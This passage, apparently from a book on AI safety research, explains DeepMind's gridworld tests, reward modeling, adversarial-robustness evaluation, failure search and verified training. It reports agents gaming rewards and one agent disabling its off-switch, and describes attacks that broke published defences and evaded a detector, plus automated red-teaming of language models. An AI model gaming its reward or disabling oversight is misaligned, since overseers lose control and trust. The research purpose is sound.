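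| Robustness | Safe exploration | Water around an island breaks the robot | Enters the water while learning |

The island fits the definition of robustness poorly. The designers want the robot to stay out of the water even while it is learning, so they give it a separate reading of its distance from the water. A learning algorithm that only maximises reward does not use that reading. The reward leaves out part of what the designers want, which would normally make this a specification problem.

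### Lava and hidden boxes

In the lava world, an agent learns to reach a goal by crossing a lake of lava on a bridge. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The agent trains on only one map, because training on many versions would make the test map familiar. Leike and colleagues wrote that the agent could succeed either by looking at the lava at each step and steering around it, or by learning the path that stays farthest from the lava on the training map. The second method is a safety reserve of the kind Varshney described.

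The friend-or-foe world has three rooms, each with two boxes and one reward. In one, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the other box. In the third, the reward is placed at random.

Suppose the agent has been choosing the left box 80% of the time. The friend puts the reward on the left, so the agent finds it 80% of the time and would do better by always choosing left. The foe puts it on the right, so the agent finds it 20% of the time. Against the foe, the agent should toss a coin, which wins half the time however well the foe predicts. Leike and colleagues trained agents separately in each room but wanted one algorithm that worked in all three. Unlike the adversary in Szegedy and colleagues' work, their foe moves the reward rather than altering what the agent sees.

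### How A2C and Rainbow performed

Leike and colleagues tested two recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is "on-policy", which means that it learns how well its current behaviour works, including its random moves. Rainbow is "off-policy" and learns how well the best behaviour would work if the agent could follow it. Each used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps in each environment. The researchers ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. Discarding those runs made the averages steadier, but it also made the agents look better, and it is an odd choice for a safety test, where the worst runs matter most.

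Even so, both did badly when the bridge moved. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points on the test map, and A2C averaged −78.5. An agent that reached the goal in 20 steps would have scored about 30, and one that spent all 100 steps walking into a wall would have scored −100. Some agents did spend the whole episode walking into the same wall, and others ran straight at the lava.

A2C learned to choose at random against the foe and handled all three rooms almost optimally. Rainbow instead kept walking up into a wall until a random exploratory move took it left or right. This worked reasonably well early in training but less well by the end, when only 1% of its moves were random.

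Rainbow also drank the whisky, because it estimated the value of the position after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold. When the researchers gave it an on-policy learning rule, it learned to avoid the whisky. Both algorithms learned to cross the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

In the boat race, the garden, and the side-effects and supervisor environments, both algorithms earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score. In the off-switch environment, A2C learned to disable the switch, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as earlier theory had predicted. Leike and colleagues expected most of these failures, since neither algorithm could discover what the reward left out. The specification results therefore mostly illustrate the definition. The lava result is better evidence of a weakness, although it comes from small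 networks trained on only one map.

Leike and colleagues argued that an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because becoming more robust will usually earn it more reward, but that a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. They wrote that this "seems to suggest" that specification should be the higher priority for safety research.

The argument depends on the agent being able to act on the incentive. The agents in the lava test had finished learning, so they could not learn from the points they lost there. The argument works better for a very capable agent that could foresee its own weaknesses, and Leike and colleagues chose their problems with very powerful agents in mind.

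### The addition of assurance

The gridworlds left out interpretability (the study of how trained models work inside) and formal verification because both were hard to express as gridworlds. Leike and colleagues still thought both were needed to complement testing. In September 2018, Ortega and Vishal Maini published a broader division with a third part, assurance. They described it only as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research", according to Vika's (2018) LessWrong announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

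The *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) lists the workshop's topics under specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining the system's purpose, and includes reward hacking, side effects, fairness and learning people's preferences. Robustness means designing the system to withstand perturbations, and includes adaptation, verification, worst-case performance and safe exploration. Assurance means monitoring and controlling the system's activity, and includes interpretability, privacy and the ability to interrupt the system. According to *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), DeepMind described robustness research as dealing with distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration.

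DeepMind used "robustness" much more narrowly than the Future of Life Institute's 2015 priorities, where the word covered everything. Much of what Russell and colleagues had called validity now fell under specification, and much of what they had called control fell under assurance.

Most failures are easy to place:

| Failure | Part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a video game circles a harbour for points and never finishes the race | Specification | Points are a poor substitute for winning |
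| A car reads a stop sign with small stickers on it as a speed limit sign | Robustness | The objective is right, but an attacker has altered the input |
| A program that tells cats from dogs meets its first fish | Robustness | The input is unlike the training data |
| A bank cannot find out why its program refuses certain loans | Assurance | Staff cannot understand or check the system |
| An agent disables its own off-switch | Specification and assurance | The reward favours it, and people lose control |

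DeepMind's researchers classified interruptibility, the ability to switch a system off, in two ways. "AI Safety Gridworlds" treated it as a specification problem, while Krakovna's list puts it under assurance. Both make sense because specification and robustness concern why a system goes wrong, while assurance concerns whether people can notice and stop it. A single failure can easily involve assurance and one of the other two.

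Verification is similarly hard to place. Krakovna listed it under robustness, perhaps because many proofs concern changes to a model's input, but a proof also gives people a reason to trust the system.

### The Georgetown briefs

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University presented the division to policymakers in a series of briefs in 2021. The overview defines robustness as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits "even in unfamiliar settings", specification as matching the system's behaviour to the designer's intentions, and assurance as whether human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. That definition of assurance is close to interpretability and leaves out control. The overview does not cover how to train operators or fit AI into existing networks, though it describes both as important. The brief on robustness is mainly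 about adversarial examples.

In their *Key Concepts in AI Safety* brief on specification, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguished three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer actually uses, which might penalise slowness and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does in practice.

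One of Rudner and Toner's real cases is a program Amazon developed to rate job applicants. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but the program learned to favour applicants who resembled past hires, and it marked down CVs containing words such as "women's". Rudner and Toner treat this as misspecification. The engineers also took several months to discover the problem, which is a failure of assurance.

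Toner and Acharya later used the division to count papers. They replaced specification with reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people, and assurance with interpretability. They found eight relevant groups of papers that cite one another, with 15,197 papers in all, less than 1% of AI research. About 6,200 papers were in the robustness groups, 5,000 in interpretability and 4,000 in reward learning.

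The largest robustness group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the subject's prestige had drawn researchers away from related problems. But their search terms probably exaggerated its dominance. They searched for "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use that phrase throughout machine learning. They also found reward learning an awkward fit for AI safety, since much of the work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

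### Learning the reward from people

DeepMind researchers made reward learning the centre of a plan for specification. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend. Under their proposal, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a network called a reward model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent learns by reinforcement from the model's predictions. OpenAI had trained a simulated agent to do a backflip in much the same way.

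The aim was to solve every specification problem at once. If a user can teach the reward model that disabling an off-switch is bad, nobody has to write a special rule for off-switches. Leike and colleagues gave a short existence proof in support. If any courses of behaviour avoid the specification problems, there is a reward function that rewards only those courses, and an agent that maximises it perfectly will behave well. The proof shows that the goal is not contradictory, but they acknowledged that it gives no reason to think a network could learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

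The plan assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Agents trained on simpler tasks would help people judge results that they cannot easily judge alone. For instance, a user training an agent to write a fantasy novel could have other agents summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues did not know whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate. They also left aside whose preferences an agent should follow.

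### Where the boundary fails

The boundary between specification and robustness is clear in the gridworlds because researchers wrote both R and R\* by hand. A learned reward blurs it, because unfamiliar inputs can make the objective itself wrong, as with the cleaning robot moved to a factory floor.

Leike and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. This is a specification problem by the gridworlds test, because the agent's reward differed from what the designers wanted. But the reward model had been good enough to train on before, and the new agent exploited errors that nobody was correcting, so this also looks like a robustness failure in the reward model.

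The test gives no firm answer, as a hypothetical delivery robot shows. The robot's reward model learns from people's ratings of summer trips. It gives 10 points for a delivery and takes away 100 for hitting someone, as the designers want. In snow the model fails to recognise people, so it takes away nothing when the robot hits someone. If engineers compare R with R\* only over summer trips, the two agree and trouble in winter is a robustness problem, but if they include winter trips, the two differ and it is a specification problem. If they included every possible situation, a learned reward would almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so nearly every problem would count as specification.

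Rudner and Toner's account of image classifiers raises the same difficulty, even though no agent is involved. They describe the usual training objective, making as few mistakes as possible on a given set of images, as a stand-in for classifying any image correctly. On that view, even misclassifying the stop sign with stickers is a specification failure, because the objective covered only the training images.

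It is more useful for an engineer to ask which component is wrong. An ordinary agent needs the reward only while it is learning. If the delivery robot has stopped learning, engineers should test its policy, which may still avoid people in snow if the robot's own perception copes. If the robot keeps learning through the winter, it may come to treat collisions as harmless, and the reward model needs ratings of winter behaviour. Leike and colleagues wanted to keep these checks separate. They pointed to a comparison of learned rewards with the true scores in nine Atari games, where the two matched well in some games, such as Q\*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. Outside games, engineers usually have no true score to compare with, only more feedback from people.

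Some failures are hard to classify even when each component is checked separately. An agent can learn from a correct reward and still competently pursue a different goal in new conditions, which researchers later called goal misgeneralisation. Under the gridworlds test, this would count as a robustness problem, even though the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

Specification and robustness also overlap in their remedies. Leike and colleagues thought distributional shift was more serious for the reward model than for the agent's policy, because engineers can sometimes retrain a policy if the reward model is intact. They proposed collecting feedback throughout training, so that the user could correct the reward model as the agent reached new situations. They also suggested adversarial training and better estimates of uncertainty, both familiar from research on robustness. A panel at Krakovna's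 workshop linked reward gaming to adversarial examples, as Amodei and colleagues had in 2016, but warned that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over.

In the usual attack on a classifier, the attacker can change any pixel, whereas an agent has to create the misleading scene in its surroundings. Nobody had a general definition of the perturbation set for such cases. Leike and colleagues suggested training other agents to look for weaknesses and having the user review their findings, but they feared that this might need more feedback than users could practically give.

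Learned rewards also weaken the 2017 argument for putting specification first, which relied on agents having an incentive to become more robust. An agent whose reward model overrates some bad outcome has an incentive to exploit the error instead. Robustness research on reward models is therefore also specification research, and the agent can't be expected to do it unprompted.

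## How DeepMind searched for rare failures

DeepMind's safety team had argued for putting specification first, but the laboratory also had a group, Robust and Verified Deep Learning, that worked mainly on robustness. Its members included Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal and Pushmeet Kohli, who had come from Microsoft Research in about 2017. These four published the group's programme on DeepMind's blog in March 2019.

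*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug, as programmers do, as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. Good results on a test set do not rule out bugs, because the examples cover only part of what the designers want. Kohli and colleagues therefore wanted engineers to list further properties a model should have. For example, a small change to a picture should not change its label, a robot should never enter certain dangerous states, and a physical prediction should obey the laws of physics.

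The 2019 programme had three parts. Testing searches for inputs that violate a property, training tries to produce models that satisfy it, and formal verification tries to prove that no input violates it. In this programme, a specification could include robustness as one of its properties, whereas the safety team treated specification and robustness as separate problems. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

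Kohli thought reliability was as central to AI as staying up is to a bridge. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, he explained the problem with ordinary tests by comparing them to job interviews. A few questions can reveal a lot about a candidate because the interviewer knows roughly how people think, but nobody can make the same assumptions about a neural network.

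### Why random tests miss rare failures

If an agent fails in a share p of its episodes, the chance that N independent episodes contain no failure is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If a delivery robot falls over once in 10,000 trips, engineers need about 30,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. They would still learn little from one fall about how often the robot falls or why.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagined a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not sell a car that crashes more often than that, but to find out by ordinary testing it would have to drive at least 100 million miles. (An appendix overstates the difficulty. It puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes at more than 50%, but the formula gives about 14%.)

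Engineers can save most of this effort by looking for failures on purpose. The result then depends on how well they look.

### Defences that only looked robust

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They defined adversarial risk as a model's average loss when every image receives the worst change in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and report the loss it causes. The paper calls the gap between the two "obscurity":

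obscurity = adversarial risk − loss under the chosen attack

Suppose a model labels 100 photographs correctly, but for 80 of them some permitted change would make it fail. If the attack finds such a change for only 30, the researchers will report 70% accuracy under attack when the true figure is 20%. An ordinary test can be too high or too low by luck, and using more images reduces that error. But a weak attack always overstates accuracy, because the failures it finds are real and it misses others, and using more images doesn't correct this.

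Uesato and colleagues reproduced the original tests of several published defences and then tried stronger attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection. The limits on each pixel are on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Defence | Images and limit | Accuracy in original type of test | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the image as a JPEG | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
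| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | About 1% |
| Clean the image with a second network | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Move the image towards those seen in training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | No lower |

The cleaning network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, but the attackers did not know what the defence was. Its designers had also tested it with images built to fool the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues attacked the cleaner and the classifier as a single network, following the gradient through both, and reduced accuracy from 75% to zero. They attacked random resizing by looking for image changes that worked on average over many sizes.

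JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so they attacked this defence with a method that does not need one. The method nudges all the pixels up or down in a random pattern, tries the opposite pattern, and compares the model's scores. By averaging over many patterns, it estimates which changes will do the most damage. It also defeated the defence that moves images towards the training data, whose long calculation had made the gradient vanish. Both defences are further cases of gradient masking, the problem OpenAI had described a year earlier.

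A detector that used a model of what ordinary images look like flagged 99.7% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of normal images. When the adversarial examples were also optimized to score as ordinary under that model, the detector caught none of them.

Adversarial training held up against the gradient-free attack. The network classified 51% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 47% under a gradient attack. The gradient-free attack succeeded on only 0.2% of the images where the gradient attack had failed. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence far from conclusive, since a better attack might still exist. The network was also robust only in comparison with the others, because it misclassified more than half of the images under the gradient attack.

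Weak evaluation remained common. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were incorrect. They thought this was in large part because security is hard to evaluate, and they offered advice on how to evaluate it.

### Searching for mazes that defeat an agent

DeepMind's researchers tested agents by searching for situations in which they fail, rather than for pixel changes. The more direct of their two methods searches for the conditions that minimise an agent's expected reward. A program changes the surroundings slightly, runs the agent, and keeps the changes that make the agent do worse.

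Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, applied this to agents that explore a 3D maze from a first-person view to find a goal. The agents had trained on computer-generated mazes and on average did as well as people. The search still found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which they failed to reach the goal. When one agent failed in a maze, others tended to fail there too, even those with a significantly different network design. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produced mazes with a high chance of failure, and that the agents kept failing in the mazes the search had found even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

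This is strong evidence that an average can hide a serious weakness. It is weaker evidence about how the agents would do on the mazes they had trained for, because the search produced mazes that the training program could not have generated, as Biagiola and Tonella later pointed out. Some of the failures may therefore be due to distributional shift. But a person who can find the way through a complicated maze can also manage a simple one, so the failures show that the agents had not learned to navigate in the way their scores suggested.

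### Learning where an agent will fail

Direct search works well when small changes make the agent perform slightly better or worse, but badly when the only result is "failed" or "did not fail" and failures are very rare. One of the agents in "Rigorous Agent Evaluation" fell over about once in 110,000 episodes. A search that altered the agent's starting pose a little at a time would produce a long run of successes, which wouldn't indicate which changes had made a fall more likely.

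Uesato, Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The fully trained agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

The method relies on weaker versions of an agent failing in ways related to how the final version fails. Suppose an early driving agent crashes on 20% of sharp bends and 2% of gentle ones, and the final agent crashes on 0.02% and 0.002%. A predictor trained on the early agent would greatly overestimate the final agent's crash rate, but it would still rate sharp bends as ten times as dangerous as gentle ones, and the search uses only the ranking. To choose each test, the program draws 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions at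 random and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

The researchers tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car round a track, and hitting a wall counted as failure. In the other, a humanoid body had to stay standing from a given starting pose, and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. They compared the predictor with random testing and with a simple alternative, replaying the conditions that had caused failures in training, most recent first. The figures are the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents for each task, with the range in brackets:

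| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Learned predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the predictor to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. Random testing of the humanoid would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, which is more episodes than the agent's whole training used. Replay did poorly in driving because the agent had trained on harder tracks, and fewer than 20 of those tracks could occur in the test.

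The savings in time were smaller than the savings in episodes. Finding a fall took 77 hours by random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the search was 61 times faster overall. For driving it was 27 times faster. Kohli and colleagues claimed that failures that would have taken days to find now took minutes, but they left out the training time. However, the saving in episodes matters more for a physical car, because each test needs a vehicle and a human driver.

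To estimate how common failures are, rather than just find them, the researchers used a form of importance weighting, which Amodei and colleagues had discussed for distributional shift. The program draws a starting condition at random and keeps it with a probability that depends on the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A humanoid's starting pose with a predicted chance of 4% is kept ten times as often as one with 0.04%, so a fall from it counts one-tenth as much. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, this method needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000.

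Such estimates can also help engineers choose between agents. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Reliability went up and down during training, so the latest version was not necessarily the best.

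The failure predictor gave more modest results when Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested it independently in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. Their agents parked a car, walked as a humanoid and drove round a track. Of 100 starting conditions the predictor chose, an average of 13 caused failures in parking, 1 in walking and 5 in driving, compared with about 1 in each task for random testing. These agents failed more often than DeepMind's humanoid, so the predictor had less room to reduce the number of tests needed to find a failure.

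Biagiola and Tonella found more failures by starting from conditions in which the agent had failed during training and changing the features that most affected the prediction. One version of this search found 27, 4 and 42 failures. They preferred another version, which found only 13, 3 and 11, because its failures were more varied and an engineer learns little from near-repeats of the same crash.

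### What a failed search leaves open

Kohli and colleagues accepted that no amount of testing, even if well targeted, can guarantee how a system will behave. The group worked on proof methods such as interval bound propagation to provide such guarantees.

The predictor can miss some failures, because a very good agent may fail in ways that its weaker versions never did. For example, a driving agent that has learned to take corners at high speed might skid where slower versions were safe. If the predictor rates such corners as harmless, the program will seldom test them, and with a limited number of episodes it will often underestimate the failure rate. For the humanoid, the researchers reduced this risk by using a predictor that predicted higher chances of failure for poses unlike those in its training data. They also suggested running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount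 of testing.

Simulators also leave things out. The driving agent was alone on the track with only walls to hit, so no search through track shapes could have revealed how it would react to a pedestrian. "Rigorous Agent Evaluation" also restricted its search to conditions that could occur in the agent's normal environment. This made it possible to estimate how often the agent would fail, which the maze search could not do, but it excluded the unfamiliar conditions that Amodei and colleagues had worried about.

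### Automated searches on language models

Researchers have since used similar searches on language models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) covers both game-playing agents and language models. In a simulated football game, a program repeatedly altered the starting positions and kept those in which the agents fell furthest short of a reference player. In one, three defenders failed to stop a slow opponent, who went past them and scored. For language models, a related program called Rainbow Teaming keeps a varied collection of prompts that cause bad answers and uses them to produce new prompts.

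*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) is closer to DeepMind's work on failure rates. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted answer, then uses the prompts with the highest probabilities to forecast how the risk will grow as more people use the model. The paper describes deliberately searching for rare behaviour as another natural approach. Its forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, so they could fail if people start using the model differently.

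## How DeepMind trained and verified robust networks

Besides searching for failures, Kohli and colleagues wanted to train networks that meet a specification and to prove that they meet it. DeepMind's researchers did most of this work on image classifiers, for which the specification is simply that no change in the perturbation set should alter the label.

### Training against the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated adversarial training as a single problem:

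minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(θ, x + d, y) over all d in S ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, S for the perturbation set and L for the loss. The part in brackets represents an attacker looking for the permitted change d that increases the loss the most on one image. The rest represents the trainer choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. If the average were almost zero, hardly any permitted attack could succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

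Solving the attacker's problem exactly is NP-hard, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent. This attack starts from a random change within the limit and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is essentially the single-step version. DeepMind typically used ten steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, which made training take roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

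Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the approximation was good. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and it reached similar losses each time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and that a network trained this way would therefore resist all such attacks. Under their strongest attacks, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They concluded that secure networks were "within reach" and invited other researchers to try to break theirs.

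However, the method doesn't guarantee robustness, because training reduces the loss that the attack finds, and the true worst loss may be much higher. Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated changes with a far higher loss might exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues gave an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They tried to make a small network misclassify a handwritten 8 by changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. An attack that took 200 steps from each of ten starting points failed, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a 2.

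### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues computed an upper limit on the damage any change could do, instead of looking for a bad change. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it.

The program starts with a range for each input value. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1, its range is [0.4, 0.6]. The program uses the input ranges to calculate the ranges for the first layer, uses those to calculate the ranges for the second, and continues to the output.

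Most layers compute weighted sums. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6]. The sum is lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and highest in the opposite case, 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. The output therefore lies in [1.2, 1.8]. For a whole layer, it is quicker to keep track of the middle of each range and its half-width:

new middle = W × old middle + b

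new half-width = |W| × old half-width

W is the layer's table of weights, |W| is the same table without minus signs, and b is now a list of constants that the layer adds. In the example, the middle is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the range is again [1.2, 1.8].

A ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, is even simpler to handle, because the program only has to apply the rule to both ends of the range. The range [1.2, 1.8] stays the same, and [−0.5, 0.3] becomes [0, 0.3].

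At the output, each label has a range of scores. If the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label, then no permitted change can alter the answer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, while Reluplex may have to split the problem into a huge number of cases.

This fast method can produce ranges that are much too wide. For example, a − a is always zero, but if a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and a program treats the two terms as separate numbers, it will compute a range of [−0.2, 0.2], because the first could be 1.1 while the second is 0.9. The same thing happens in a network whenever two units depend on the same pixel and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The excess grows from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

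Gowal and colleagues removed some of this excess at the last layer by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose a hidden unit h lies in [0.8, 1.2], the correct label scores 3h, and a wrong label scores 2h + 0.3. Bounded separately, the scores lie in [2.4, 3.6] and [1.9, 2.7], which overlap, so these bounds can't rule out the wrong label scoring higher. But the wrong score minus the correct one is 0.3 − h, which lies in [−0.9, −0.5], so the correct label always scores higher.

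### Training a network to be provable

The larger improvement came from using the ranges during training. For each image, the program builds a set of worst-case scores by taking the bottom of the range for the correct label and the top of the range for every other label. The training loss is then

κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Training therefore rewards the network both for being right and for having ranges narrow enough to prove it. Among networks that are equally accurate, it favours those for which the crude interval calculation happens to work well.

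This is hard to do from the start of training, because the ranges in an untrained network are enormous. Gowal and colleagues began with κ = 1 and a perturbation limit of zero, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowered κ to 0.5 or 0 and raised the limit. In a test on digits, networks trained without the gradual increase in the limit never exceeded 11.35% accuracy, about the same as answering "one" every time.

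Training with intervals was fast. On digits, one pass through the training data took a small network 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training. A rival method for training provably robust networks, by Wong and colleagues, took two minutes.

To measure the results, Gowal and colleagues used a slower, exact solver and gave it up to ten minutes per image. If neither this solver nor a cheaper fallback could settle a case in time, they counted the image as an error. The table compares their verified error, the share of test images for which they could not prove that every permitted version gets the right label, with the best figure previously published. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, and the limits are on a scale of 0 to 1:

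| Images and limit | Previous best verified error | New verified error | Error found by attack | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.11% | 1.06% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 6.12% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 45.09% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 65.23% | 50.51% |

The true worst-case error lies between the error found by attack and the verified error. For digits with a limit of 0.3, it is between 6.12% and 8.05%, a narrow range that no future attack within the limit can widen.

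Some of the improvements are smaller than they look. When Gowal and colleagues ran Wong's method themselves on digits with a limit of 0.1, it reached 3.01%, better than the published 3.67%. On CIFAR-10, the same DeepMind group's *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) had already reached 73.33%, though with a slightly smaller limit of 7.65/255. The interval method did worse than Wong's on CIFAR-10 at the smallest limit.

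More surprisingly, a network trained with the crude interval bound could adapt until that bound was nearly tight, at least for larger limits. Most researchers had assumed that better guarantees would need tighter bounds, which take more computation. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, intervals alone gave a verified error of 68.44%, compared with 67.96% from the exact solver. With a limit of 2/255, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%, respectively.

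This training made the networks less accurate on unaltered photographs. The CIFAR-10 network with the larger limit misclassified half of them, compared with about 17% for the same study's ordinarily trained network. The guarantee covered only 32% of the test images. Gowal and colleagues found that training with intervals left many of the network's first-layer weights at or near zero, and suggested that this method strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn.

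They also trained the first provably robust network for ImageNet, using pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation limit of only 1/255. It had 8 million weights and 1.8 million hidden units, compared with 300 hidden units in each network that Katz and colleagues had checked with Reluplex the year before. Its verified error was 93.87%, so the proof covered about 600 of 10,000 test pictures. With a thousand labels, always giving the same answer would have produced an error of 99.9%. The result shows that the calculation can run on a large network, though the classifier was not good enough for practical use.

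### Verification as a search for the largest violation

Intervals are cheap enough to use at every step of training. When a network is already trained, engineers can afford a slower method that gives tighter bounds. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, treated verification as a search for the worst violation of a property. For a classifier, they looked for the permitted input that maximises

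score of a wrong label − score of the correct label

If the maximum is below zero, the wrong label never outscores the right one. If this holds for every wrong label, the network's answer cannot change. But finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, like the attacker's problem in adversarial training. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore looked for an upper bound on the maximum, because if the bound is below zero, the maximum must be too.

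They obtained it by duality, a standard technique in optimisation. The idea is to drop the constraints that make a problem hard and charge a price for breaking them. The earlier example of a − a shows how this works. Intervals treat the two terms as separate numbers, u and v, each in [0.9, 1.1], and forget that u must equal v. The largest possible u − v is then 0.2, although the correct answer is 0. Now charge a price p for any difference between them, and maximise

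(u − v) − p × (u − v) = (1 − p) × (u − v)

With a multiplier of 0, the maximum is still 0.2. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers it to 0.1, and a multiplier of 1 lowers it to 0, the correct answer. A multiplier of 2 is too high and gives 0.2 again. No multiplier can give a result below the true maximum, because the penalty is zero whenever u and v are equal. Every multiplier therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the program can search for the one that gives the lowest bound.

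In a network, the constraints are the equations that connect each unit to the layer before. Each equation gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that weights violations of that equation. Once the multipliers are fixed, the large problem splits into many small, easy ones, each involving a single unit or input. The program then adjusts the multipliers to lower the bound, which remains valid whenever the program stops. The method works with ReLUs and also with smooth units, which Reluplex could not handle.

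"Training verified learners with learned verifiers" used a second network to suggest the dual variables for computing the bound. The second network does not have to be trusted, because a bad suggestion can make the bound too loose to prove the property but cannot make a false property look true.

Dvijotham and colleagues described their method as "sound but incomplete". It is sound because any property it proves holds, and incomplete because it may fail to prove a property that holds. Suppose the largest difference between a wrong score and the correct one is −0.3. If the method gives an upper bound of −0.1, it has proved the network's answer safe. If it gives 0.2, the answer is still safe, but engineers cannot tell this from the bound, and they have no example of a failure either. Attacks, by contrast, can prove only that a network is unsafe.

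### Specifications other than image noise

The same calculation can check any property that limits a weighted sum of the network's outputs, if the set of permitted inputs is simple enough. Dvijotham and colleagues gave the example of a network whose output should never fall when an input rises. A lender might want a program that scores loan applications to have this property, so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. For a given applicant, the permitted inputs are all those at least as high in every respect, and the property is that the score is no lower. Another example limits both how many inputs an attacker may change and how far, which would describe someone who can tamper with only a few sensors.

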